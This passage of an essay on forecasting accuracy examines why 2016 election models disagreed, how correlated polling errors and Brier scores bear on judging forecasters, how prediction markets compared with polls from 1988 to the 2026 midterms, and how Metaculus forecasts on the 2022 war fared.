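| Daily Kos | Model based on polls | 8% |
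| HuffPost | Model based on polls | 2% |
| Princeton Election Consortium | Model based on polls | under 1% |

The Hypermind figure is implied by its Brier score of 0.61. It is twice the PredictWise figure, so either Betfair's and PredictIt's prices were far lower or PredictWise moved the combined price away from 50%. Iowa's winner market isn't in the table because it paid out on the popular vote, which Clinton won. *Metaculus on the election* (Anthony, 2016) reports that many Metaculus users gave Trump 5% or less.

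Good Judgment Open had a second forecast for the same event, *If Donald Trump wins the Republican nomination* (2016), in which 1,864 people forecast which party would win if Trump was the nominee. Once Trump was nominated, this was the same question as the one in the table, but the crowd's last forecast was 15% instead of 24%. The gap probably reflects who answered and how recently they had updated, so a difference of a few points between crowds probably means little.

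### How the same polls gave 1% and 29%

All the sites that averaged polls found similar margins between Clinton and Trump, as the Princeton Election Consortium (2016) noted afterwards. The sites disagreed about how far off their averages might be.

Suppose 16 polls of one state each have a typical sampling error of 4 points on the lead, because each reached a limited number of people. Averaging them cuts this error to 4/√16, or 1 point. But averaging doesn't remove the error that arises if all 16 pollsters tend to miss the same kind of voter. If this shared error is typically 3 points, the total is √(1² + 3²), or about 3.2 points, and a hundred more polls would hardly reduce it.

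The neuroscientist Sam Wang, who ran the Princeton site, calculated how many points Trump would have to gain on Clinton in every state to draw level in the Electoral College. In *Final Projections 2016* (Wang, 2016), the answer was 2.2. If the typical shared error is σ points and errors follow a bell curve, Trump's chance was

1 − Φ(2.2 ÷ σ)

which is the calculation used earlier for the Brexit polls.

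| Typical shared error | Trump's chance |
|---|---|
| 0.8 points | 0.3% |
| 1.1 points | 2% |
| 2 points | 14% |
| 3 points | 23% |
| 4 points | 29% |

Wang said he had assumed a shared error of less than a point, while FiveThirtyEight's allowance was equivalent to about four points. With those two assumptions, the formula gives the two sites' published forecasts. Their models were more complicated, but the difference in assumed shared error seems to explain most of the gap between the forecasts. Wang's last post also gave Trump a 7% chance under a revised error of 1.1 points. That is higher than the 2% in the table, and is consistent with a curve with fatter tails.

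### Three states, separate or linked

A forecaster who works state by state also has to decide whether the state forecasts can be wrong together. Suppose Clinton has an 80% chance in each of three states. Her chance of losing all three is 0.8% (0.2³) if the results are independent, but 20% if the three states always vote the same way.

Real states fall somewhere in between. Suppose there is a 75% chance that the polls are about right, in which case she has a 95% chance of winning each state, and a 25% chance that they overstate her support everywhere, in which case she has a 35% chance in each. Her overall chance of winning each state is still 80%.

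| Outcome | Independent | Partly linked | Always together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton wins all three | 51.2% | 65.4% | 80% |
| Clinton loses at least two | 10.4% | 18.5% | 20% |
| Clinton loses all three | 0.8% | 6.9% | 20% |

If forecast errors in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin are linked, Clinton's position is much riskier when she needs only one of the three states, but safer when she needs all of them. Before the vote she seemed to have states to spare, so a model that linked the states would give Trump a better chance. In the end she needed all three and lost them all.

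FiveThirtyEight had given Trump a 21.1% chance of winning Michigan, 23% in Pennsylvania and 16.5% in Wisconsin. Chance's *Epic Fail?* explains that it would be unfair to judge the site by multiplying these into a 1 in 125 chance of winning all three, because FiveThirtyEight didn't treat the states as independent. If they had always moved together, his chance of winning all three would have been 16.5%. Picking out the forecasts that turned out worst also makes any forecaster look bad.

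Linking the states in a forecast helps little if the forecast assumes too small a shared error. HuffPost linked them using correlations between their Democratic vote shares from 1932 to 2012. But it estimated the size of the national polling error from the uncertainty in its own average of national polls, with an allowance for undecided voters. That uncertainty mostly reflects how closely the polls agree, and polls that share a fault can agree very closely. According to Quartz's *The polls didn't fail, we just chose to ignore the math*, Reuters ignored linked errors altogether and gave Clinton a 90% chance, which still left Trump a better chance than HuffPost gave him.

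### What the polling inquiry found

Before the result was known, the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body, set up a committee to review the polls. Its report, *An Evaluation of 2016 Election Polls in the United States* (Kennedy, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2017), found that the national polls were among the most accurate since 1936. They showed Clinton ahead by 3.2 points, about one point more than her margin in the popular vote. State polls were off by an average of 5 points, the most since 2000 (Hawaiʻi Public Radio, 2017).

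The next table compares HuffPost's final polling averages with the results in eight close states. A minus sign means that Trump was ahead.

| State | Clinton's lead in the polls | HuffPost's chance of a Clinton win | Clinton's actual lead | Polls too favourable to Clinton by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 6.2 | 99.4% | −0.8 | 7.0 |
| Michigan | 6.7 | 99.2% | −0.2 | 6.9 |
| Pennsylvania | 4.5 | 99.3% | −0.7 | 5.2 |
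| North Carolina | 1.5 | 83.1% | −3.7 | 5.2 |
| Florida | 1.6 | 87.9% | −1.2 | 2.8 |
| Ohio | −1.1 | 26.7% | −8.1 | 7.0 |
| Iowa | −3.2 | 10.6% | −9.4 | 6.2 |
| Nevada | 2.0 | 85.2% | 2.4 | −0.4 |

The committee found good evidence that many voters decided late. About 13% of voters in Wisconsin, Florida and Pennsylvania made up their minds in the final week, and they favoured Trump by nearly 30 points in Wisconsin and by 17 in the other two states. If earlier polls showed these voters evenly split, their late decisions shifted the margin in Wisconsin towards Trump by up to 3.9 points (0.13 × 30), more than half of the polling error there.

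Polls also erred because their samples included too many college graduates, who are more likely to answer surveys and in 2016 were more likely to support Clinton. Many pollsters did not correct for this, and state pollsters were only about half as likely as national ones to make the correction, according to the Pew Research Center. The director of a New Hampshire poll told PolitiFact that its results "snapped back to being accurate" once he made it. The committee found much less support for the theory that Trump's voters had been too shy to tell pollsters the truth.

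Both causes affected many states at once, so the errors were linked. But nobody could have known the direction of the errors in advance. Kennedy and colleagues compare the direction of polling error in any given election to a coin flip, and in 2000 and 2012 the polls had underestimated the Democrats. A forecaster in 2016 therefore had good reason to allow for a shared error in either direction, but not to adjust the polls towards Trump.

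An AAPOR review found that the national polls of 2020 had their largest error in 40 years, so shared errors can't be blamed only on faults specific to 2016. The New York Times reported that in 2017 many polling experts were coming to think the 2016 errors were correctable.

### Why fifty states are not fifty tests

*Election forecast performance* (2016) averaged each forecaster's Brier scores across the states. The bottom row gives the score for a forecast that every state would vote as it had in 2012.

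| Forecast | Average Brier score by state | Chance of a Trump win overall |
|---|---|---|
| FiveThirtyEight | 0.066 | 29% |
| The New York Times | 0.076 | 15% |
| PredictWise | 0.076 | 11% |
| Slate | 0.076 | 10% |
| Princeton Election Consortium | 0.077 | under 1% |
| Daily Kos | 0.080 | 8% |
| HuffPost | 0.090 | 2% |
| Same as 2012 | 0.125 | – |

The Princeton site gave Trump under a 1% chance and The New York Times gave him 15%, yet Princeton scored almost as well. Their scores could be close because a state's Brier score depends only on the probability for that state. In the three-state example, all three forecasters would get identical state scores, even though their estimates of the chance of losing all three states differ by a factor of 25. State scores therefore can't show whether a forecaster linked the states correctly, and failing to do so was the main error in 2016.

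Most states are also of little use for comparing forecasters, because nobody doubted how states like Wyoming or California would vote and every forecaster scored close to zero on them. Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin alone account for about four-fifths of the gap between FiveThirtyEight's and HuffPost's scores, based on the probabilities the two sites published.

The close states, in turn, were not separate tests of whether the polls leaned one way. If *n* states have polling errors with a correlation of ρ, their average is worth about as much as

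n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent states. Pundits named up to 13 battleground states in 2016. With a correlation of 0.5, they were worth 13/7, or fewer than two. Even with 0.3, they were worth fewer than three.

Counting correct calls is an even worse way to judge forecasts. Wang called more states correctly than anyone else BuzzFeed News examined, because he alone expected Trump to win North Carolina, yet he was also among the most confident that Clinton would be president. Comparing the number of wrong calls with the number expected from a forecaster's probabilities is a little better. HuffPost's probabilities implied 1.25 wrong states on average and FiveThirtyEight's implied 5.37, and each site got five wrong. But linked errors make the number of wrong calls vary much more between elections than independent errors would, so five misses are weaker evidence against HuffPost than they seem.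 Stitch Fix's *Be Wrong the Right Number of Times* (2016) describes this comparison as probably the weakest test one could devise.

The same caution applies to praise. Simply Statistics' *Not all forecasters got it wrong* (2016) points out that 15 of 16 state results fell inside FiveThirtyEight's ranges, as one would expect if they were 95% ranges. A slightly larger error shared across states would have put several results outside their ranges at once, just as most of the COVID-19 experts' ranges missed the same number.

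### Forecasters who read one another

Good Judgment Open's crowd was not independent of the models. *What Can Data from Good Judgment Open Tell Us* (Beckwith, 2016) found that the crowd's forecasters cited FiveThirtyEight more often than any other website, which helps explain why their forecast was close to Silver's. Good Authority scored this crowd as the most accurate of the five sources it compared, ahead of Hypermind, but FiveThirtyEight was not among the five. The comparison's two writers had both worked on the Good Judgment Project.

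Averaging forecasts did not remove the shared error either. On election day, Good Authority advised readers to trust the average of the forecasts, which was a five-point Clinton win. The Conversation's *The madness of crowds, polls and experts confirmed by Trump victory* reports that a panel of political experts had her ahead by 4.4 points on the eve of the election. Both figures were further from the result than the national polls were.

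Good Judgment Open's crowd also gave only a 4% chance that one candidate would win the popular vote and the other the Electoral College, in *Will the winner of the popular vote in the US presidential election* (2016). That happened, so this forecast was worse than the 24% forecast of a Trump win. If the same people made both forecasts, at least 20 of those 24 points must have been for an election in which he also won the popular vote.

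The Brexit and Trump forecasts were not fully independent tests of the same people. Of the 1,740 people who had forecast the referendum on Good Judgment Open, the 215 who had thought Brexit at least somewhat likely gave Trump a 30% chance in early November, while the rest gave him 15%. Someone who generally expects upsets will look good after two in one year, but may look bad when the favorites win.

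### What the modellers said went wrong

Wang wrote in *Looking ahead* (2016), the morning after the election, that he had underestimated the shared error by a factor of five: "Polls failed, and I amplified that failure." He had set his estimate of that error in July, when it seemed a minor detail. He later decided to stop focusing on probabilities and to report the lead with its uncertainty, such as "two points, plus or minus two". That may be easier to understand, but he would still have to get the uncertainty right.

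Natalie Jackson, who built HuffPost's model, wrote that its structure was sound and that the polls had been wrong. She also admitted that she had trusted polls too much, and said Silver had been right to warn that they could all err in the same direction. Her admission is more convincing than her defence of the model, which was partly meant to estimate how wrong the polls might be.

The statistician Andrew Gelman worked on Slate's forecast with Pierre-Antoine Kremp. Their model linked the states' polling errors, though perhaps too weakly. But when they updated it with early-voting figures, they treated the errors in those figures as independent. *Election forecasting updating error* (Gelman, 2016) explains that this pushed Clinton's estimated chance of winning too close to 100%.

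Drew Linzer, who ran the Daily Kos model, conceded less, arguing in Votamatic (2016) that no reading of the public polls supported predicting a Trump win. This is a good defence of making Clinton the favourite, but it doesn't explain why her chance should have been 92% or 98% instead of 71%.

### Was 29% a good forecast?

Silver's defenders can point out that he argued before the vote that polls could miss in the same direction in many states, and they did. His site also had the best state scores, although those scores depend heavily on three states whose results were linked.

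Dan Gardner, who wrote a book about superforecasters with Philip Tetlock, argues in *Forecasting the Trumpocalypse* that we can't be sure even a 10% or 20% forecast of a Trump win was wrong. As with Brexit, the result alone can't show which forecast was right. It favours the 29% forecast over the 1% forecast by 29 to 1, but over The New York Times' 15% forecast by only about 2 to 1.

The size of the polling error is better evidence about the forecasts' assumptions than who won. Clinton would lose only if the polls overstated her margin by more than 2.2 points, and she fell about 0.8 points short of winning, so the shared error was about 3 points. If the typical error were 0.8 points, as Wang had in effect assumed, the chance of an error that large in Trump's favour would be about 1 in 11,000. If it were 4 points, the chance would be 23%. Wang's original assumption is therefore very hard to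 defend.

But a typical polling error of 2 points, which would have given Trump a 14% chance, fits a 3-point miss almost as well as a typical error of 4 points, which would have given him 29%. The 4-point assumption also puts a lot of probability on misses of 6 or 8 points, which did not happen. We can't tell from the 2016 election alone which forecast was better. We would need the polling errors of many elections, and the large national error in 2020 is some evidence for the 4-point assumption.

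## Election markets against polls, 1988 to 2026

The single polling error in 2016 was too little evidence to choose between a 14% forecast and a 29% one. Election markets have a longer record, because people have bet on every American presidential election since 1988 in markets set up to produce forecasts. Traders can use the polls and anything else they know, which could make their prices more accurate than the polls. The comparison depends largely on how one interprets the polls, so a fair test has to choose an interpretation before looking at the results.

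### Two contracts in Iowa

The Iowa Electronic Markets opened in 1988 with a vote-share contract, which pays one cent for each percentage point of the vote a candidate receives. A price of 40 cents therefore means that traders expect the candidate to get about 40%. In 1992 Iowa added a winner contract, which pays $1 if the candidate wins the popular vote and nothing otherwise. No one may invest more than $500, the average stake has usually been under $50, and some vote-share markets had only about a dozen active traders.

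In 1988 the final prices in these small markets came closer to the result than Gallup, Harris and four other major polls, according to *When Markets Beat the Polls* (Stix, 2008). *Prediction Market Accuracy in the Long Run* (Berg, Nelson and Rietz, 2008) compared 964 national polls from the five elections of 1988 to 2004 with vote-share prices from the same time. The price was closer to the result 74% of the time. More than 100 days before the vote, the market was significantly more accurate than the polls in all five elections.

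### Why correcting the polls changes the winner

Erikson and Wlezien (2008), in *Are Political Markets Really Superior to Polls as Election Predictors?*, accept these figures but think the comparison is unfair. A poll in May measures how people would vote in May, while a market price in May is a forecast for November. Large leads usually shrink during a campaign, and early polls tend to understate support for the party in power, so an informed reader would not treat 60% in a May poll as a forecast of 60% in November.

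They therefore turned each poll into a forecast before comparing it with the price. For each of the last 200 days of a campaign, they used past elections back to 1952 to fit the formula

forecast share = 50 + a + b × (poll share − 50)

where *b* is the part of a lead that tends to survive and *a* corrects for the understatement of the governing party. About 200 days out, *b* is below 0.4, and by the end it is about 0.8. The formula for each election used only earlier elections, so a trader could have applied it at the time.

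Suppose the president has 60% in a May poll, and the vote-share price is 55 cents. If *a* is zero and *b* is 0.4, the corrected poll gives 54%. She wins 53% of the vote, so the raw poll was 7 points too high, the price 2 points and the corrected poll 1 point. The traders beat the raw poll because they expected her lead to shrink, but the formula also reduces her lead, so their success doesn't show that they knew anything beyond the polls.

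The table gives the average error in percentage points over each campaign.

| Election | Iowa price | Raw polls | Corrected polls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 3.93 | 5.55 | 2.86 |
| 1992 | 5.68 | 7.06 | 4.21 |
| 1996 | 1.01 | 5.32 | 1.76 |
| 2000 | 0.84 | 3.08 | 1.16 |
| 2004 | 0.89 | 1.52 | 0.79 |
| All five | 2.41 | 4.46 | 2.13 |

The correction halves the polls' error and reduces the share of days on which the market was closer from 75% to 45%. Averaging a week of corrected polls lowers their error to 1.7 points and puts them ahead of the market in four of the five elections. The correction also reverses the finding about early forecasts. The market easily beat raw polls months before the vote because raw polls are least accurate then, but it did worst against corrected polls in those same months.

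However, the corrected polls lead in the table because of 1988 and 1992, when the market was new. In the other three elections, the price was off by an average of 0.9 points and the corrected polls by 1.2. Erikson and Wlezien suggest that traders in 1992 may have trusted an economic model with an excellent record, which forecast 56% of the two-party vote for George H. W. Bush, 11 points too high. Traders may have learned from this, or the later elections may have been easier for them to predict.

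The winner contracts seem to give a more decisive result. Erikson and Wlezien used the typical size of past errors to convert each corrected poll into a probability. If the forecast share is 54% and the typical error is 4 points, the chance of winning is Φ(4 ÷ 4), or 84%. This probability was closer to the outcome than Iowa's price on 87% of days. In 1996, for example, the polls implied an average 92% chance of a Bill Clinton win, while the price implied 71%.

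However, they averaged the plain gap between probability and outcome, which favours confident forecasts. This is not a proper score, so a forecaster can improve her average by exaggerating, as in the earlier example of the die. Erikson and Wlezien also calculated that betting every day on whichever candidate the polls suggested was underpriced would have made a 15% profit. That test doesn't reward overconfidence in the same way, but it covers only four elections, and one large upset could have wiped out the gains.

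### A price of 5% or 95%

Erikson and Wlezien blame the winner market's poor performance on traders who overvalued long shots, as bettors on horse races often do. Early in a campaign, the Iowa market's prices stayed near 50% even when the polls implied a very likely winner.

If a 5-cent contract has a 3% chance of paying out, its buyers lose 40% of their money on average. Errors like this can persist in prices near zero because few traders will tie up their money for months to gain a cent or two by betting against the contract. The favourite's price is too low for the same reason, so a price of 95% may mean a true chance of 97% or more.

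A limit on investment makes this worse. With $500, an enthusiast can buy 10,000 contracts on the long shot at 5 cents each, but a sceptic can buy only 526 on the other side at 95 cents, so it takes 19 sceptics to match one enthusiast. The day before the 2008 election, an Iowa contract on Barack Obama cost 92 cents, according to *Prediction Without Markets*. A trader certain that Obama would win could have made at most about $43 on $500.

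Fees can keep a price away from 100% even when everyone agrees on the outcome. In 2020, PredictIt took 10% of a trader's profit and then 5% of any money she withdrew. If she paid 95 cents for a contract certain to pay $1, she would have 99.5 cents after the first fee and 94.5 cents after the second, less than she started with. Weeks after news organisations had called the 2020 election for Joe Biden, his contracts on PredictIt were still selling for around 90 cents. Some buyers of Trump contracts expected the courts to overturn the result, but fees and trading limits gave everyone else little reason to correct the price. For the buyer of a 5-cent long shot, the same fees only raise the chance she needs to break even from 5% to 5.8%.

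If polls are corrected for their known faults, market prices should be too. This is usually done by pushing prices away from 50%, as extremizing does with a crowd forecast. A price of 90 cents implies odds of 9 to 1, and raising those odds to the power 1.5 gives 27 to 1, or 96%. In the 2008 election cycle, FiveThirtyEight's corrected polls were slightly more accurate on average than the raw prices on Intrade, a commercial market. Corrected Intrade prices were more accurate than the corrected polls, especially early in the campaign and in races that were still uncertain.

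Correcting both the polls and the market prices therefore made the market more accurate again, at least in 2008. Erikson and Wlezien had also tried correcting both for the Iowa vote-share market, but there the polls were still more accurate on 64% of days. The two results are compatible because vote-share prices are mostly near 50 cents, where there is no long shot to overvalue. But the 2008 result is much weaker evidence than the same number of independent races would provide, because the races all took place in one year and their polling errors were linked.

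### 2020, 2022 and 2024

Shortly before the 2020 election, FiveThirtyEight gave Biden an 89% chance of winning and betting markets gave him about 60%. Biden won, so FiveThirtyEight has the better Brier score, 0.01 compared with 0.16. The markets look better state by state. *How Prediction Markets Beat Polls* found that states the markets priced at 50% were toss-ups, but so were states where FiveThirtyEight gave the Democrats about 74%. A model that is well calibrated over many elections can still be this far off in one year if the polls err in the same direction in most states, as they did in 2020 by overstating Biden's support.

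The post suggests that traders did better partly by distrusting Democratic leads in states where the polls had been wrong in 2016. That worked because the 2020 polls erred in the same direction. In 2022, traders on PredictIt and Polymarket gave Republicans a roughly 70% chance of taking the Senate, compared with FiveThirtyEight's 59%, but Democrats kept it. Traders may again have assumed that the polls overstated Democratic support, which would have made their forecasts less accurate this time.

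In 2024 the markets predicted the presidential election better than the models. On the eve of the vote, Polymarket's price implied around a 60% chance that Donald Trump would win, while Nate Silver's model showed an even race. A single French trader had bet more than $30 million on Trump through several Polymarket accounts, and critics suspected that he was distorting the price. He said he made the bets because he thought the polls were wrong. He had paid for private surveys that asked people how they expected their neighbours to vote, in case Trump's supporters were reluctant to disclose their own choice.

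Trump's victory made him tens of millions of dollars, but it can't show whether his surveys gave him useful evidence or he was lucky. The victory was only 1.2 times as likely under a 60% forecast as under a 50% one. Large bets can improve a price if the bettor has good evidence, and Polymarket did not limit them as the Iowa market did. But they also make the price depend more on one person's judgment and less on the crowd's.

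If one trader pushes a price too high, others should profit by correcting it. Suppose a Trump contract costs 60 cents on one exchange and 54 on another. Buying Harris at 40 cents on the first and Trump at 54 cents on the second costs 94 cents and pays $1 whichever candidate wins. The political scientists Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang studied more than 2,500 contracts from the last five weeks of the 2024 campaign and found that such gaps persisted between exchanges and were most common in the final two weeks. Fees and limits partly explain the gaps, and Polymarket did not admit American customers at the time.

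Clinton and Huang also found that prices pointed to the right outcome on 93% of PredictIt's contracts, 78% of Kalshi's and 67% of Polymarket's. PredictIt had the tightest trading limits, so more money did not obviously produce better forecasts. But the exchanges listed different contracts, and some of Polymarket's may have been harder to forecast.

### The 2026 midterms

Erikson and Wlezien had conceded that Iowa was a "toy market" and that larger markets might do better. By 2026, markets were large enough to test this. Trading reached $8.5 billion on the 2024 American elections and $2.7 billion on those of 2026, according to *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (Radde, 2026).

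On 3 November Democrats won the House of Representatives and the Senate. The final forecasts in the table come from *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (Morris, 2026). Morris runs FiftyPlusOne, one of the models compared. Silver Bulletin is Silver's current site.

| Forecast | Method | Democrats win the House | Democrats win the Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiftyPlusOne | Model | 98% | 79% |
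| Silver Bulletin | Model | 96% | 82% |
| Polymarket | Market | 94.5% | 76% |
| Kalshi | Market | 94% | 75.5% |
| The Economist | Model | 92–93% | about 50% |

The two leading models beat both markets, and both markets beat The Economist. The differences are small except for The Economist's Senate forecast. Morris adds that FiftyPlusOne's forecast was better than Kalshi's for both chambers on each of the 95 days from the start of August. This is limited evidence that the model is better, because the 190 comparisons concern only two outcomes of the same Democratic wave. Any model always slightly more favourable to Democrats than Kalshi would have won all of them.

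Individual races provide more outcomes. McClure (2026), in *Polymarket vs FLIPR House predictions*, scored Polymarket and Silver's model, FLIPR, on 415 House districts, using forecasts from the day before the election. Polymarket's average Brier score was 0.0249 and FLIPR's was 0.0285. McClure estimated that the gap was about 1.5 times the typical variation due to chance, and called the market's advantage real but not decisive.

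Even that estimate is probably too favorable to Polymarket. It treats the districts as separate tests, but the three with the largest differences were all in North Carolina, where a single misjudgment could have affected them all. The two scores were almost identical in 289 districts, so the comparison depends on the other 126. McClure also had to leave out districts still uncalled ten days after the vote, which were presumably some of the closest.

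In forecasts made the day before the vote, Good Judgment's professional superforecasters did better than Polymarket on 16 Senate races. Their average Brier score was 0.086 and Polymarket's was 0.101, according to Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026). Alaska was still undecided when the company published these scores, but the superforecasters would stay ahead whoever won there.

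| Race, won by the Democrat | Superforecasters | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 52% | 43% |
| Kansas | 55% | 53% |
| Michigan | 84% | 75% |
| Ohio | 85% | 74% |
| South Carolina | 30% | 26% |

These five races account for all of the superforecasters' lead. In each, they gave the Democrat a slightly better chance than Polymarket did, in a year when Democrats did unusually well. The superforecasters may have had better information about each state or made one good judgment about the whole country.

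The New York Times scored markets and models on individual races over the whole campaign. Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) quotes the newspaper's conclusion that the markets did no better than the models for most of the campaign but moved ahead near election day, as polls and forecasts became stale. Morris (2026), in *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster*, objects that the final days matter least, because campaigns have already decided where to spend their money. He has an obvious interest in this argument, but it is reasonable. The markets' late advantage may also explain why Polymarket did well in McClure's comparison, which used only the last day's forecasts.

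Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, announced that market favourites had won 479 of the first 487 races, or 98%, and presented this as a victory of ordinary people over elites. Silver replied that traders had been right to trust the polls and models, but the better models had been more confident and had reached the same conclusions sooner (Boniello, 2026, *Nate Silver Brawls With Kalshi CEO Over Who Deserves Credit*).

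The 98% includes many races whose outcome nobody doubted. R Street Institute's *Prediction Markets Show America Needs More Election Competition* (2026) reports that about 270 House members won by more than 15 points. It cites a Reason Foundation analysis in which Kalshi's favourites won 99% of the 344 races without public polls and 89% of the 210 races with them. Pollsters mostly study close races, so the 89% is more informative, but there is still no rival forecast to compare it with.

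*Prediction markets vs. polls* (Williams, 2026) reports that the markets largely outperformed late polls at picking the winners of several key races. This comparison has the same problem as the Iowa one. A late poll is a measurement with a known margin of error, and the fair comparison for a market price is a forecast built from many polls.

### Elections abroad

Betting has also gone wrong outside the United States, including on Brexit. Days before the midterms, Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026) quoted a Wall Street Journal report that listed Brazil and Serbia, along with Wisconsin, among that year's big surprises. In Australia in 2019, the bookmaker Sportsbet was so sure Labor would win that it paid out bets on a Labor victory two days before the vote, but Labor lost.

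A list of famous misses doesn't show how often markets fail, because markets get less coverage when the favourite wins. At Australia's 2004 election, for instance, the betting markets correctly favoured John Howard and picked the winner in three-quarters of the marginal seats. Estimating a failure rate would require prices for every election on which people could bet, taken at a date chosen beforehand. It would also help to know how good the polls were in each country. Where polls are scarce or poor, traders have more room to improve on them but less information to use.

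### Do prices add anything to the polls?

Suppose a poll-based model and a market each miss the vote share by about 3 points. If their errors are unrelated, averaging the two forecasts reduces the typical error to 2.1 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, because traders mostly read the same polls, averaging reduces it only to 2.9 points. A market can therefore be as accurate as a model and still add little for someone who already has the model.

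Erikson and Wlezien calculated how often a gambler would win by betting that the final vote would differ from the corrected polls in the same direction as the Iowa market's price. The gambler would win 58% of the time when the price was compared with the latest poll, but only 52% when it was compared with a week's average. The price therefore helped mostly by guarding against a single odd poll, which averaging also does.

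Bettors can gather information when there are no polls. Erikson and Wlezien (2012), in *Markets vs. polls as election predictors*, found that prices in American presidential betting markets were far more accurate before opinion polling began than afterwards. The two periods cover different elections, so polling may not have caused the decline, but the finding suggests that betting was once a good substitute for polls.

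In September 2026, Matthew Yglesias used election markets to check whether the polls were exaggerating Democratic support (Yglesias 2026, *Is the blue wave forecast by polling real?*). Prices implied that Democrats were more likely to win a Senate seat in Texas or Alaska than Republicans were to win one in Michigan, so traders evidently thought the polls were about right. Yglesias found the prices useful as a guide to conventional wisdom but doubted that they added much to the polls. If traders based their view on the polls, their agreement would not be an independent check.

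When recent markets have differed from the polls, they have mostly been less favourable to Democrats. That was right about the size of Biden's lead in 2020 and about Trump's chances in 2024, but wrong in 2022 and 2026. The next table compares final market prices, which are approximate for the first three elections, with forecasts from models that Silver built. The last column divides the model's probability for the actual outcome by the market's.

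| What happened | Markets | Silver's models | Ratio in the models' favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden won, 2020 | 60% | 89% | 1.48 |
| Democrats kept the Senate, 2022 | 30% | 41% | 1.37 |
| Trump won, 2024 | 60% | 50% | 0.83 |
| Democrats won the Senate, 2026 | 76% | 82% | 1.08 |

Multiplying the ratios gives about 1.8 to 1 in favour of the models. The Brexit result alone favours someone who said 50% over the superforecasters by more than that. This question remains almost open, despite billions of dollars of trading and hundreds of scored races, because there have been so few national outcomes.

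The full American series is not much longer. It covers twelve elections, the ten presidential races from 1988 to 2024 and the midterms of 2022 and 2026. If markets and carefully interpreted polls were equally good, markets would be more accurate in at least nine of the twelve about 7% of the time by chance, and their actual record is much less one-sided than that. Markets have clearly beaten polls taken at face value, but they have been only about as accurate as corrected polls or a good model. There is some sign that markets have an advantage in the last days of a campaign, when traders can react to news that comes too late for pollsters to measure.

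## Pooling the record: surprises, false alarms and unasked questions

National elections are too rare to show who forecasts well, but forecasting platforms and prediction markets have resolved hundreds of thousands of smaller questions. Pooling these also helps correct a bias in the usual evidence about forecasters, which consists largely of events that people remember because few expected them.

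### Why a list of surprises misleads

Suppose Kai gives each of 200 feared events a 5% chance and ten of them happen, so he is perfectly calibrated. Lena gives each event a 30% chance, which is six times too high. A magazine that looks back only at the ten disasters will praise Lena, because her Brier score on them is 0.49 and Kai's is 0.90, where lower is better. Over all 200 events, including Lena's 190 false alarms, Kai does much better, with 0.05 to her 0.11.

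A list of surprises can therefore reveal probabilities that were too low, but not ones that were too high. Even a low forecast on the list may have been right, since one in twenty of Kai's events was expected to happen.

A fairer sample would include questions based on something known before the outcome. For example, one could take every event that a platform's crowd gave a 1% to 10% chance a month after the question opened, and count how many happened. Questions that expired without the event happening have to stay in the sample. Ambiguous resolutions need a separate count, or forecasts like the 8% for Russian troops in Kyiv will be left out of the record. Questions about the same crisis should count as a group, because forecasts on them tend to be wrong together.

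### Alarms in 2022

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia invaded Ukraine, Astral Codex Ten listed Metaculus' forecasts for the war. The blog chose the questions before anyone knew the answers, so they make a small but fair sample. Four of the questions concerned dangers and had deadlines within a year.

| Danger | Metaculus crowd, 28 February | Happened? |
|---|---|---|
| Three of six big Ukrainian cities fall by 1 June | 71% | No |
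| Kyiv falls by 1 April | 69% | No |
| Putin is no longer president the following February | 29% | No |
| Russia invades another country in 2022 | 12% | No |

The forecasts add up to 1.81, so the crowd expected about two of these events, and none occurred. If the four events were independent, the chance of that was about 6%. They were not independent, because a Russian army strong enough to take Kyiv would probably have taken other cities too, and this makes the result weaker evidence that the forecasts were too high. The four questions still suggest that the crowd should have lowered its probabilities, although the invasion alone would suggest raising them.

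Metaculus' *Will Russia invade any country other than Ukraine in 2022?* (2022) drew about 1,200 forecasters and ended the year at 1%. In the first days of the war, Manifold's play-money traders had given 30% and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz 20%. The economist Tyler Cowen gave no number, but predicted that Putin would next take territory further north, perhaps in eastern Estonia, unless the war in Ukraine went badly enough for Russia. That condition makes his prediction almost impossible to score. A forecast of 12% can be scored, but it is hard to fault, because the actual outcome was only 1.1 times as likely under a forecast of 1% (0.99 ÷ 0.88).

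In March 2022 Metaculus asked 13 of its most accurate forecasters about nuclear risks before the end of the year. Their median forecasts were:

- 0.35% for a full-scale nuclear exchange between Russia and the United States
- 2% for a Russian detonation that killed someone outside Russia
- 11% for any Russian detonation, including a test
- 35% for Russia placing nuclear weapons in Belarus

None of these events happened in 2022, though Putin said the first warheads reached Belarus in June 2023, so the 35% forecast may have been wrong mainly about timing. A single year without these events can hardly show whether the lower probabilities were accurate. The panel gave a fatal detonation a 2% chance, and so gave 98% to the actual outcome. Someone who had said 10% would have given that outcome 90%, so the evidence favors the panel by less than 1.1 to 1.

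Another limitation is that the panel's form accepted only whole percentages from 1 to 99, except on the question about a full-scale exchange. Many of the forecasters thought the true chance was below 1%, so their answers don't show whether they put the risk at one in a hundred or one in ten thousand.

### Calibration over thousands of questions

The tournament of 2011–2015 is the best-known pooled record of human forecasts. Moore and colleagues describe its forecasters as about 3% overconfident, although the average confidence and accuracy they report differ by 2.1 percentage points. Untrained people working alone were overconfident by 4.3 points, and trained teams by 0.7.

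The error was much larger at the extremes than these averages suggest. Forecasters said they were certain in 7.8% of forecasts, and were right in only 84% of those. Being certain of one answer to a yes-or-no question means ruling out the other, so outcomes that individual forecasters had ruled out happened roughly one time in six. The error was worst soon after a question opened. Part of it may come from IARPA's rule against asking about very unlikely events, because a forecaster who answered 0% was contradicting the organisers' view that the answer was uncertain. Forecasters should be wrong far less often when they rule out events that nobody else takes seriously.

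Metaculus has no such rule about its questions. Metaculus' *Analysis of 20,000 predictions* (2016) found that its users were well calibrated at low probabilities but overconfident at high ones. The site also publishes its crowd's average Brier score, which is less informative than it seems. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* reported an average of 0.126, but a reader who looked up the score for roughly the same period got 0.092. Neither average shows how often events given 3% happened.

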